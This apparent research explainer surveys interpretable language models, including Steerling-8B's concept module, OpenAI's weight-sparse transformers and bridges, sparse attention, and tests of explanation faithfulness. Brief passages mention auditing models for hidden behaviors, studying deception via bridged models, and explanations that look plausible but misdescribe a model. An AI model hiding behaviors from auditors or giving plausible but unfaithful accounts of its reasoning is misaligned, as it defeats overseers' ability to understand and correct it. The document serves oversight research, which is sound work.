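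This method, integrated gradients, can succeed where plain gradients fail, as with f(x) = 3 − 3·max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2. The gradient is 3 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second, so the average is 1.5 and the score is 2 × 1.5 = 3, the full effect of setting x to 0. However, the points along the path are mixtures of a word and a mask, which the model never received in training. Masking the word and running the model again would avoid this problem but would require an extra run for each word.

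Steerling-8B can also list training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues stress that this resemblance doesn't show that the passages influenced the output.

### The concept module

The concept module comes after the last ordinary layer, just before the model computes its logits. It splits the final hidden state h into three parts and adds them up again:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the *known* concepts, which have labels. A small network gives each known concept a score between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of the directions the model has learned for these concepts, each multiplied by its concept's score. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which have no labels. The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is what is left.

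The logit for a word is the dot product of h̄ with that word's weights W, so it splits into the same three parts:

ℓ = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W

Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and the weights for the word "oven" are (1, 0.5):

| Part | Score × direction | Contribution to "oven" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "baking" | 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| Known concept "law" | 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.2) | 0.1 |
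| An unknown concept | 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 |
| Residual | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.85 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 2.5 |

The total is exact because the residual makes up any difference. If the network had scored "baking" at 0, the residual would have been (2.5, 0.3), and the logit would still have been 2.5. So in ordinary use h̄ always equals h, and by this definition the finished model would make the same predictions without the module. A concept's score affects the output only if someone changes it while holding the residual fixed.

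The residual makes the module very different from a strict concept bottleneck, in which every prediction depends on the concept scores. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version without the residual in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. Madsen and colleagues tested leaving out the residual again at 1 billion parameters, but kept it because the model was clearly less capable without it.

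### Training the model to use the concepts

Since the sum is exact in any case, only training can make the concepts carry much of the prediction. The loss has four terms:

L = L_word + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_word is the loss for filling in masked words. L_concept compares the known concepts' scores with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, while the model scores each token, so the loss first combines the scores into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

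P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

For three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93, so one high score is enough to make P high. The formula treats any concept without a label as absent, even though it may be present.

L_rec trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the part of the hidden state that the correctly labeled known concepts leave out. L_indep penalizes correlation between k̂ and û to keep the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones, but it detects only linear relationships.

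Training also drops parts of the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. This encourages the model to put useful information into the concepts, since parts of the residual may be missing.

To limit concept leakage, the module replaced the model's scores with the correct labels during pretraining, always at first and half the time later. Correct labels aren't available when people use the model, so the researchers gradually reduced this to zero in a final stage of 150 billion tokens, which Guide Labs calls mid-training, and this removed the protection against leakage.

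### What the concepts cost

To find out whether the module makes models worse, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models with and without it. They used backbones of 10 million to 5 billion parameters, found the best loss at each of four compute budgets, and fitted a power law, loss = a·Cᵅ, where C is compute:

| Type of model | Exponent α without concepts | Exponent α with concepts |
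|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

With an exponent of −0.060, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 13%. With −0.070, it lowers it by 15%.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that predicting through concepts makes a model worse by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. Taken literally, the exponents suggest that this gap shrinks with scale, but the researchers think that result comes from their smallest models. The concept library is the same size for every model, so the concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the small concept models look unusually bad and the improvement with scale look steep.

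The experiment also covers a narrower range of compute than the researchers describe. They report three orders of magnitude, but the largest budget is only 17 times the smallest for ordinary models and 31 times for concept models. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of those budgets. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a fairly good forecast for a concept model, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary model of this size would have done on the same text.

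The technical report compares Steerling-8B with other groups' models. The table uses the compute estimates that Madsen and colleagues published with the report. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8K of school math problems.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
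| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 10% behind them, as Madsen and colleagues say, but their scores vary widely. LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model of the same size, and it scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B with about twice the compute. After both models were trained to follow instructions, LLaDA averaged 54.7 on a different set of six benchmarks and Steerling-8B averaged 33.6. The models learned from different text, so the module may not be the cause of the gap. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling-8B's early weaknesses to a shortage of math and code and to training that masked too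 many words. All the comparison models date from 2025 or earlier and are far behind today's best.

### Does the model become more readable with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures of readability. In their smaller models, all four improved with compute. The table gives the values for Steerling-8B at three stages:

| Measure | Better when | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training |
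|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (mismatch between scores and labels) | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown concepts | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of the prediction from concepts | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Fit between a concept's name and its words, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The trends in the smaller models were noisy, with compute explaining between 49% and 75% of the variation. Increasing model size mainly lowered the concept loss and the dependence between known and unknown concepts, while training on more text mainly improved the fit between names and words. In the earlier experiments by Ismail and colleagues, larger models were no better at detecting concepts, as measured by AUC. Longer training didn't always help either, since known and unknown concepts became much more entangled in the last third of Steerling-8B's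 pretraining.

The small concept loss is weak evidence that the concept scores are informative, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. The labeling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same 8-in-33,732 chance would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), provides better evidence, reporting an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

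The last row of the table reports a test of the model's own concept directions. For each concept in a sample, Mistral Small rated how well the name matched the words that the direction promotes most. A score of 3 means a partial match and 4 a match with some noise, so a typical name fits its direction fairly well. Pretraining doesn't directly reward this match, so the score is more informative than the concept loss. However, the judge is again the model that helped build the library, and the human study didn't cover these directions.

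### How much of the prediction comes from named concepts?

The share in the third row uses the absolute sizes of the three parts of the logit:

share = (|k̂·W| + |û·W|) / (|k̂·W| + |û·W| + |ε·W|)

For "oven" in the example, the share is (1.9 + 0.25) / (1.9 + 0.25 + 0.85), or 72%. Guide Labs reported a share of over 84% for Steerling-8B in February. The later figures are 88% after mid-training and 89% after instruction training.

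These figures combine known and unknown concepts. In the example, the known concepts account for 63%, but Guide Labs hasn't published a figure for them alone in Steerling-8B, so they could account for most of its 88% or very little of it.

Absolute sizes can also mislead when parts cancel. If the known concepts contributed +10 to a logit, the unknown concepts −10 and the residual +2.5, the formula would give the concepts a combined share of 89%, even though the logit's net value would come entirely from the residual.

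Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the concepts carry most of what the model needs for those tasks, but it leaves the same question open because the model still had the unknown concepts.

People can name the unknown concepts after training by looking at the words each concept promotes. These names are post-hoc explanations, much like the names people give to a sparse autoencoder's features. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and typing errors. Most unknown concepts score around 0.20–0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's weights, and most known ones score around 0.35–0.45, although a language model rated the two groups about equally clear.

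### Steering tests

If a concept's direction matches its name, adding that direction to the hidden state should make the model write about the concept. Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Mistral Small graded how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well written it was. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.63 to 1.37.

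Madsen and colleagues later compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. They used 72 concepts and graded both qualities from 0 to 2. The harmonic mean of the two scores is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
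| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' directions. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model having been pretrained without concepts added to its hidden states.

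They therefore added short periods of steering practice to mid-training. One new loss rewarded the model for giving the added concept a high score, and another for choosing words with a high lift for that concept. Steering improved with little effect on other abilities, but its combined score only matched prompting's score from before this training.

These results show that a concept's direction can push the model toward the right topic. They are weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without steering, particularly after it has been trained to respond to steering. Steering also adds the direction to several earlier layers, and the later layers then process it in ways that can't be predicted from the exact sum.

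### Could the model only look readable?

A user of the LessWrong forum raised a more basic objection in *Steerling-8B*, a post about the release. The user argued that training the concept scores to match labels could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

The exact sum is part of the answer, because setting "baking" to zero while holding everything else fixed would lower the logit for "oven" by 1.8.

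But the sum would be just as exact if the names "baking" and "law" were swapped, and every number in the table would stay the same. The sum also starts from a finished hidden state, so it can't show how the earlier layers produced that state. Those layers might raise the probability of "oven" because it often follows "preheat the", while the module detects that the passage is about baking. The label would then describe the passage correctly but misdescribe why the model predicted the word. Training on the labels can't rule this out, because the concept loss rewards a score for matching the label, regardless of the evidence used to compute the score.

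The difference between a concept's effect and its name matters when people try to control a model through its concepts. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppressing them without retraining the model. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the logits, words about publishing became less likely, as intended. But unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their logits. Nobody could have guessed this side effect from the concept's name, though its size could be calculated exactly in advance from the model's weights. The researchers now prevent it by subtracting only the concept's positive contributions.

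## Can training make a network's own units and connections readable?

Steerling-8B's labels apply only to its final hidden state, so they don't explain the layers that compute it. Another group of methods uses no labels. Researchers train a network to work with fewer active units or fewer connections, then find out what the remaining ones do.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for why units are hard to read is *superposition*. On this account, a network has more features to represent than it has units, so it gives the features directions that overlap. Here is how two units could hold three features:

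| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When only A is active, the hidden state is (1, 0). A later layer can detect each feature by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. This correctly gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are active together, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87), and the layer computes 0.5 for each, half the correct strength. The arrangement works well when features are seldom active together, but unit 1 responds to all three features, so it is hard to label.

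A unit that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, because units can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, if two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each unit responds to both features, even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

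Anthropic made an early attempt to discourage superposition during training by changing the function inside each unit. Its softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each value by its share in a softmax over the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) turns the values 4 and 1 into about 3.8 and 0.05, so weak values nearly vanish while strong ones change little. This made more units readable but worsened the model's predictions. Rescaling the layer's output restored them. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the work, reports that the researchers came to believe the rescaling may have allowed superposition to return through the small values.

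### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

A more drastic approach is to remove nearly all of the connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small language models trained this way on Python code at OpenAI.

A transformer has a hidden state for each token, and every layer takes input from this state and adds its results to it. Each number in the state is a *channel*. Attention heads copy information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately, using units called neurons. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to every channel.

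After each training step, the OpenAI researchers removed connections by keeping a limited number of weights in each matrix, those largest in absolute value, and setting the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.6. Training began with all the weights, and the limit fell gradually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The researchers also set about three quarters of the values passing through each layer to zero.

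Spreading a concept over many channels uses up many of the network's few connections, because every neuron that uses the concept needs a connection to each channel. Training therefore favors giving a concept its own channel. The researchers also added a separate, dense table that adjusts the logits according to the most recent token, so that the network doesn't waste connections on common pairs of tokens. People can read this table directly.

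### Finding the circuits

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it must work out from earlier code whether a variable is a set or a string.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit here consists of *nodes*, such as single neurons and the places where a layer takes input from a channel or adds to it, and *edges*, which are the nonzero weights between nodes. The researchers switched nodes off by fixing them at their average value over the training data. To choose which ones to keep, they gave each node a learned number that turns it on or off, and minimized

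task loss + k · (number of nodes left on)

where k sets how much the size of the circuit matters. An on-off switch has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, the same obstacle that Wu and colleagues faced with tree regularization. Here the researchers simply used the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

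The circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. They could do the tasks with the rest of the model switched off. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed.

Removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, because each neuron had fewer connections and there were more possible connections to use.

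### How the model closes a quotation

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It starts with two neurons in the first MLP layer. One, a "quote detector", gives a positive value for either kind of opening mark. The other, a "quote type classifier", gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single mark.

The circuit then uses one attention head, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current token's query by the keys of the tokens so far, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of those tokens' values. In this circuit, the quote detector provides the key, the quote type provides the value, and the query is a constant positive number.

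Suppose the query is 5, and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.97 or −0.97. The model then closes the string with a double mark if the output is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few other edges to rule out, the researchers think someone could have found this circuit from the weights alone, without a task to guide the search.

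### A prediction from the bracket circuit

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head responds to whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for the short flat list.

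The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even with every node switched on. The researchers could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, since the researchers used the circuit to correctly predict mistakes on inputs they had not used to find it.

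The researchers interpreted circuits for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even among these, the bracket circuit was much harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only some did, and the difference was smaller.

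Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use. One test used a nonsensical task in which the "right" answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she" correctly. In another case, an attention head focused on the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned one. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did, but may have made this problem worse. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but Drori doesn't take them as evidence against sparse training. Because of this problem, a 16-fold difference in circuit size doesn't necessarily mean a 16-fold difference in how simply the models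 work.

### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Chips for neural networks multiply large blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little computation. Many neurons also become permanently inactive during training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI expect to reduce the computation needed but doubt that such models can ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

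In a post announcing the paper (2025), Leo Gao therefore hopes eventually to train a more modest model, one that is fully readable and about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He thinks understanding one model completely could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think. In another post, on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to pretrain a special model a downside of the approach, but accepts it because sparse weights guarantee that few parts of the network interact.

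### Bridges to an existing dense model

Most of the models people want to understand are dense and already trained, so OpenAI researchers tried training a sparse model to follow a finished dense model layer by layer. This comes closer than any other work in the field to moving a dense network's knowledge into a readable one.

Before each attention or MLP layer, a *bridge* translates between the hidden states of the two models. Its encoder f turns the dense state d into an estimate of the sparse state s, and its decoder g does the reverse. The bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its features are the channels of a working language model. Training adds three losses to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

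L_match = Σᵢ [error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

L_dense→sparse = Σᵢ KL(y, sparse model continued from fᵢ(dᵢ))

L_sparse→dense = Σᵢ KL(y, dense model continued from gᵢ(sᵢ))

The index i runs over the layers, and y is the dense model's own prediction. The error is a squared distance adjusted for the size of the hidden state. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal.

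L_match makes the translations accurate on average, but a small error in the wrong direction could still ruin the prediction. To prevent this, the other two losses use a combined run in which one model runs up to layer i, its hidden state is translated, and the other model runs the remaining layers. They penalize differences between the resulting prediction and the dense model's own. With four attention layers and four MLP layers, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign each layer to one of the two models. To save computation, training covers only the paths that switch between models once.

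Circuit distillation matches only the pattern of similarities in the attention heads' outputs. A bridge instead gives every channel in the sparse model a specific direction in the dense model, so researchers can change a readable channel in one and test the effect in the other:

change in d = strength × (new channel value − old channel value) × r

Here r is the channel's direction in the decoder, and the strength ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a channel is +2 for double quotation marks and −2 for single ones, and r is (0.1, 0.3). At a strength of 0.5, switching the channel from +2 to −2 adds 0.5 × (−4) × (0.1, 0.3) = (−0.2, −0.6) to the dense hidden state.

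The researchers reported two such experiments, both on the same four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and used the sparse model's "quote type" channel to change the quote type from double to single. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

For the other experiment, the researchers trained a different sparse model with its own bridges. In Python, lines that begin with words such as "if" and "while" end in a colon, and one of the sparse model's channels is strongly negative on these lines. The researchers gave the dense model a line ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, and moved the channel toward its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply, so the edit seems to have changed only part of what the dense model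 uses.

These results are preliminary, as the researchers say. They come from only two experiments on a very small model, and the researchers picked each channel by hand. The dense model responds to a direction found through the sparse one, but the experiments don't show that the two models use the same circuits. The dense model could also detect quotation marks in several other ways that the sparse model doesn't copy.

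Bridges also don't avoid the large amount of compute that sparse training requires. The researchers think explaining a leading model's behavior on all text would take too much compute, so they suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important kind of behavior, such as deception or refusing requests.

### Can single weights be described?

Even in a sparse model, a weight that belongs to one readable circuit might do other things elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether one short description can cover everything a weight does.

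Researchers set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to another language model. That model wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a short piece of code. One weight in OpenAI's sparse model, for example, mattered when the current token was "import" or "from".

To score a rule, the researchers measured the loss with the weight active only where the rule applied, and then with it active only everywhere else:

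recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The *inverse* uses the same formula, but with the weight active only where the rule doesn't apply. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. With the weight active only where the rule applies, the loss is 2.001, so the recovery is 0.9. With the weight active only elsewhere, the loss is 2.008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, above the passing mark of 0.75. Whatever its score, a rule fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens.

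The researchers tested the winning rules on new text, first on one sample and then on ten. To pass the stricter test, a weight had to score well on average across the ten samples, by a margin too large to be noise. The table gives the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed:

| Model | Training text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 35.3 | 15.0 |
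| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | Varied text | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which falls between the results of the two tests but matches neither. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. On the stricter test, weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to have a valid description as those in the other model. The exact percentages are less reliable because they changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

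A rule shows when a weight matters, but not what it does. The rules cover only nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that depended on the subject of a sentence, even if a person could describe it easily. But descriptions of individual weights can show details that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron responds to verbs of speech. Some of its weights raise its value for words such as "said", while others lower it for words such as "thought" and "believed".

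### Sparse attention in a model that is already trained

Much of the compute OpenAI's method requires goes into training a sparse model from scratch. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead started from trained models and made only the attention sparse.

An ordinary attention head gives every token it can attend to at least a little weight, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each link between two tokens. The gate is open with probability

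P(open) = σ(q · k)

where q is one token's query and k the other's key. If the dot product is −6, the gate is open only about 0.25% of the time. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training then minimizes

(expected number of open gates) + λ · (loss − target)

with a λ that adjusts automatically. When the model predicts text better than the target requires, λ falls, and training closes more gates. When predictions get worse than the target, λ rises and training repairs them.

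In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the attention links remained active, so on most tokens a typical head did nothing. In OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% remained. Performance fell slightly, though Draye and colleagues describe this as no loss. They set the target losses slightly above the original ones, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo, which correspond to increases in perplexity of about 2% and 4%.

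The circuits also became simpler. Accounting for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer required up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. When the sparse GPT-2 had to repeat a string of letters, each of the few heads it needed attended to a token a fixed distance back, an easy way to copy a sequence.

This is probably the most practical of the sparse methods, since it works on an existing model of useful size. But it leaves the MLP layers dense. An open gate shows that information passed from one token to another, but researchers need other tools to find out what it was.

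### Codebooks and small experts

Training can also limit which hidden states are possible. The survey of readable language models by Gao, Meng and colleagues describes *codebook features*, a method from Tamkin and others. It replaces each hidden state with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list, the codebook. Training minimizes both the usual language-model loss and the difference between the original hidden state and its replacement:

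L = L_word + β · ‖h − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)‖²

where the c's are the selected codes and β sets the balance. A sparse autoencoder can scale each of its features up or down, while a code is either present or absent. The codes are also on the model's own path to the output, so they pass the critical-path test. Many codes turned out to match recognizable ideas without any labels. However, the experiments used fairly small language models and few tasks, so it isn't clear how well the method would work at a larger scale.

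Mixture-of-experts models use a different kind of sparsity. They replace an MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Researchers can see which experts handled a token, but an ordinary expert handles too many subjects to label usefully.

MONET (Park et al., 2024) makes the experts much narrower by using 262,144 of them per layer. Storing so many separate networks would take too much memory, so MONET builds each expert from two shared parts, with 512 options for each part (512 × 512 = 262,144). Many of the experts specialize in recognizable topics. When the researchers switched off the experts associated with one subject or programming language, performance fell mainly in that area.

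MoE-X, from Yang and others (2025), has larger experts but keeps most of their neurons inactive, and its router favors the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. It predicted text better than GPT-2, and its neurons were easier to describe than the features of a sparse autoencoder. GPT-2 is a weak baseline, though, and no one has shown that either system can match a leading model.

### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

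All these methods are based on the assumption that ordinary training leaves a network's units hard to interpret. Several groups challenged this assumption in 2026. If they are right, there is much less to gain from special training.

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In one famous circuit from an image classifier, a feature for cars appeared to spread into several neurons for dogs. Researchers, including Cammarata, thought this stored the car feature for later layers to recover. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

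Cammarata instead explains most neurons that seem to mix unrelated features by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think they were unrelated. Superposition implies that a small network will pack unrelated features into the same neuron, but Cammarata found that a small network's neurons cover broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds.

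Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative values are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures come from preliminary checks and depend on the cutoff below which weak responses are ignored.

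*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports more systematic tests. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron values in the experts of a newer Qwen model to zero on every pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which made the test easier. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong values with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

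*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the hidden state. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron raises the probability of "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Each fact was usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

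These findings also reduce the need for sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons can describe a model as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's features, and they used these neurons to trace circuits. In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had been trained further.

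The case for sparse training concerned both units and connections, but the new evidence is mostly about units. A person may know what every neuron in a dense model responds to and still be unable to follow how thousands of weights produce those responses. In tests by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, at most 1.5% of the weights in dense models had a reliable description. But those models were small, and one of them, Pythia-70m, dates from 2023. If newer architectures make neurons more readable, as Cammarata believes, they might do the same for connections.

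A model's size also affects how hard it is to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a researcher writing as inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many active neurons per token, and a person tracing a prediction would have to account for all of them.

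## How can one test whether the readable part is true to the model?

A decision tree, a concept layer or a description of a neuron can make sense to people and still misdescribe the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it correctly reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would base a legal decision on a false account of how the model made its prediction.

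Building the explanation into the model doesn't remove this danger. Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise" and want such models to face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of what a language model relies on, until several experiments cast doubt on this reading. Attention weights are on the path from input to output, so a part can pass the critical-path test and still mislead people about the reasons for an answer.

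Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so there will always be an input where it fails. It is more useful to measure how often it fails and on which inputs, and some tests measure this much better than others.

### Agreement on ordinary inputs

The easiest test is fidelity on held-out data, the share of new but ordinary inputs on which the readable model and the network give the same answer. It works for models that make their own predictions, such as decision trees and student models. Low fidelity is enough to reject an explanation, but a readable model that matches the network on most inputs can still fail on a small group of them.

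Suppose a network recommends a reduced dose of a drug for patients who are over 80 or have kidney disease, and a standard dose for everyone else. Someone explains it with a tree that has a single fork, "over 80?". Of 10,000 new patients, 600 have kidney disease, and 100 of those are also over 80:

| Patients | Number | Tree and network agree |
|---|---|---|
| No kidney disease | 9,400 | 9,400 |
| Kidney disease, over 80 | 100 | 100 |
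| Kidney disease, 80 or younger | 500 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) |

The tree misdescribes the network's recommendation for five out of six patients with kidney disease, who are the patients most at risk from a wrong dose. A doctor who trusted the tree would think kidney disease has no effect on the network's recommendation. A second fork would fix this and raise fidelity by five points, but a strong penalty on the tree's size could outweigh that gain. Measuring fidelity separately for patients with kidney disease would reveal the error, but only if someone thought to check that group.

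Simplifying a network's hidden states can lose a feature in a similar way. One common simplification keeps only the few directions in which the hidden states vary most. In one experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a model whose hidden states were reduced to two such directions still identified an easy feature perfectly. It did no better than chance on a hard feature until the researchers kept at least four.

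### Agreement on unfamiliar inputs

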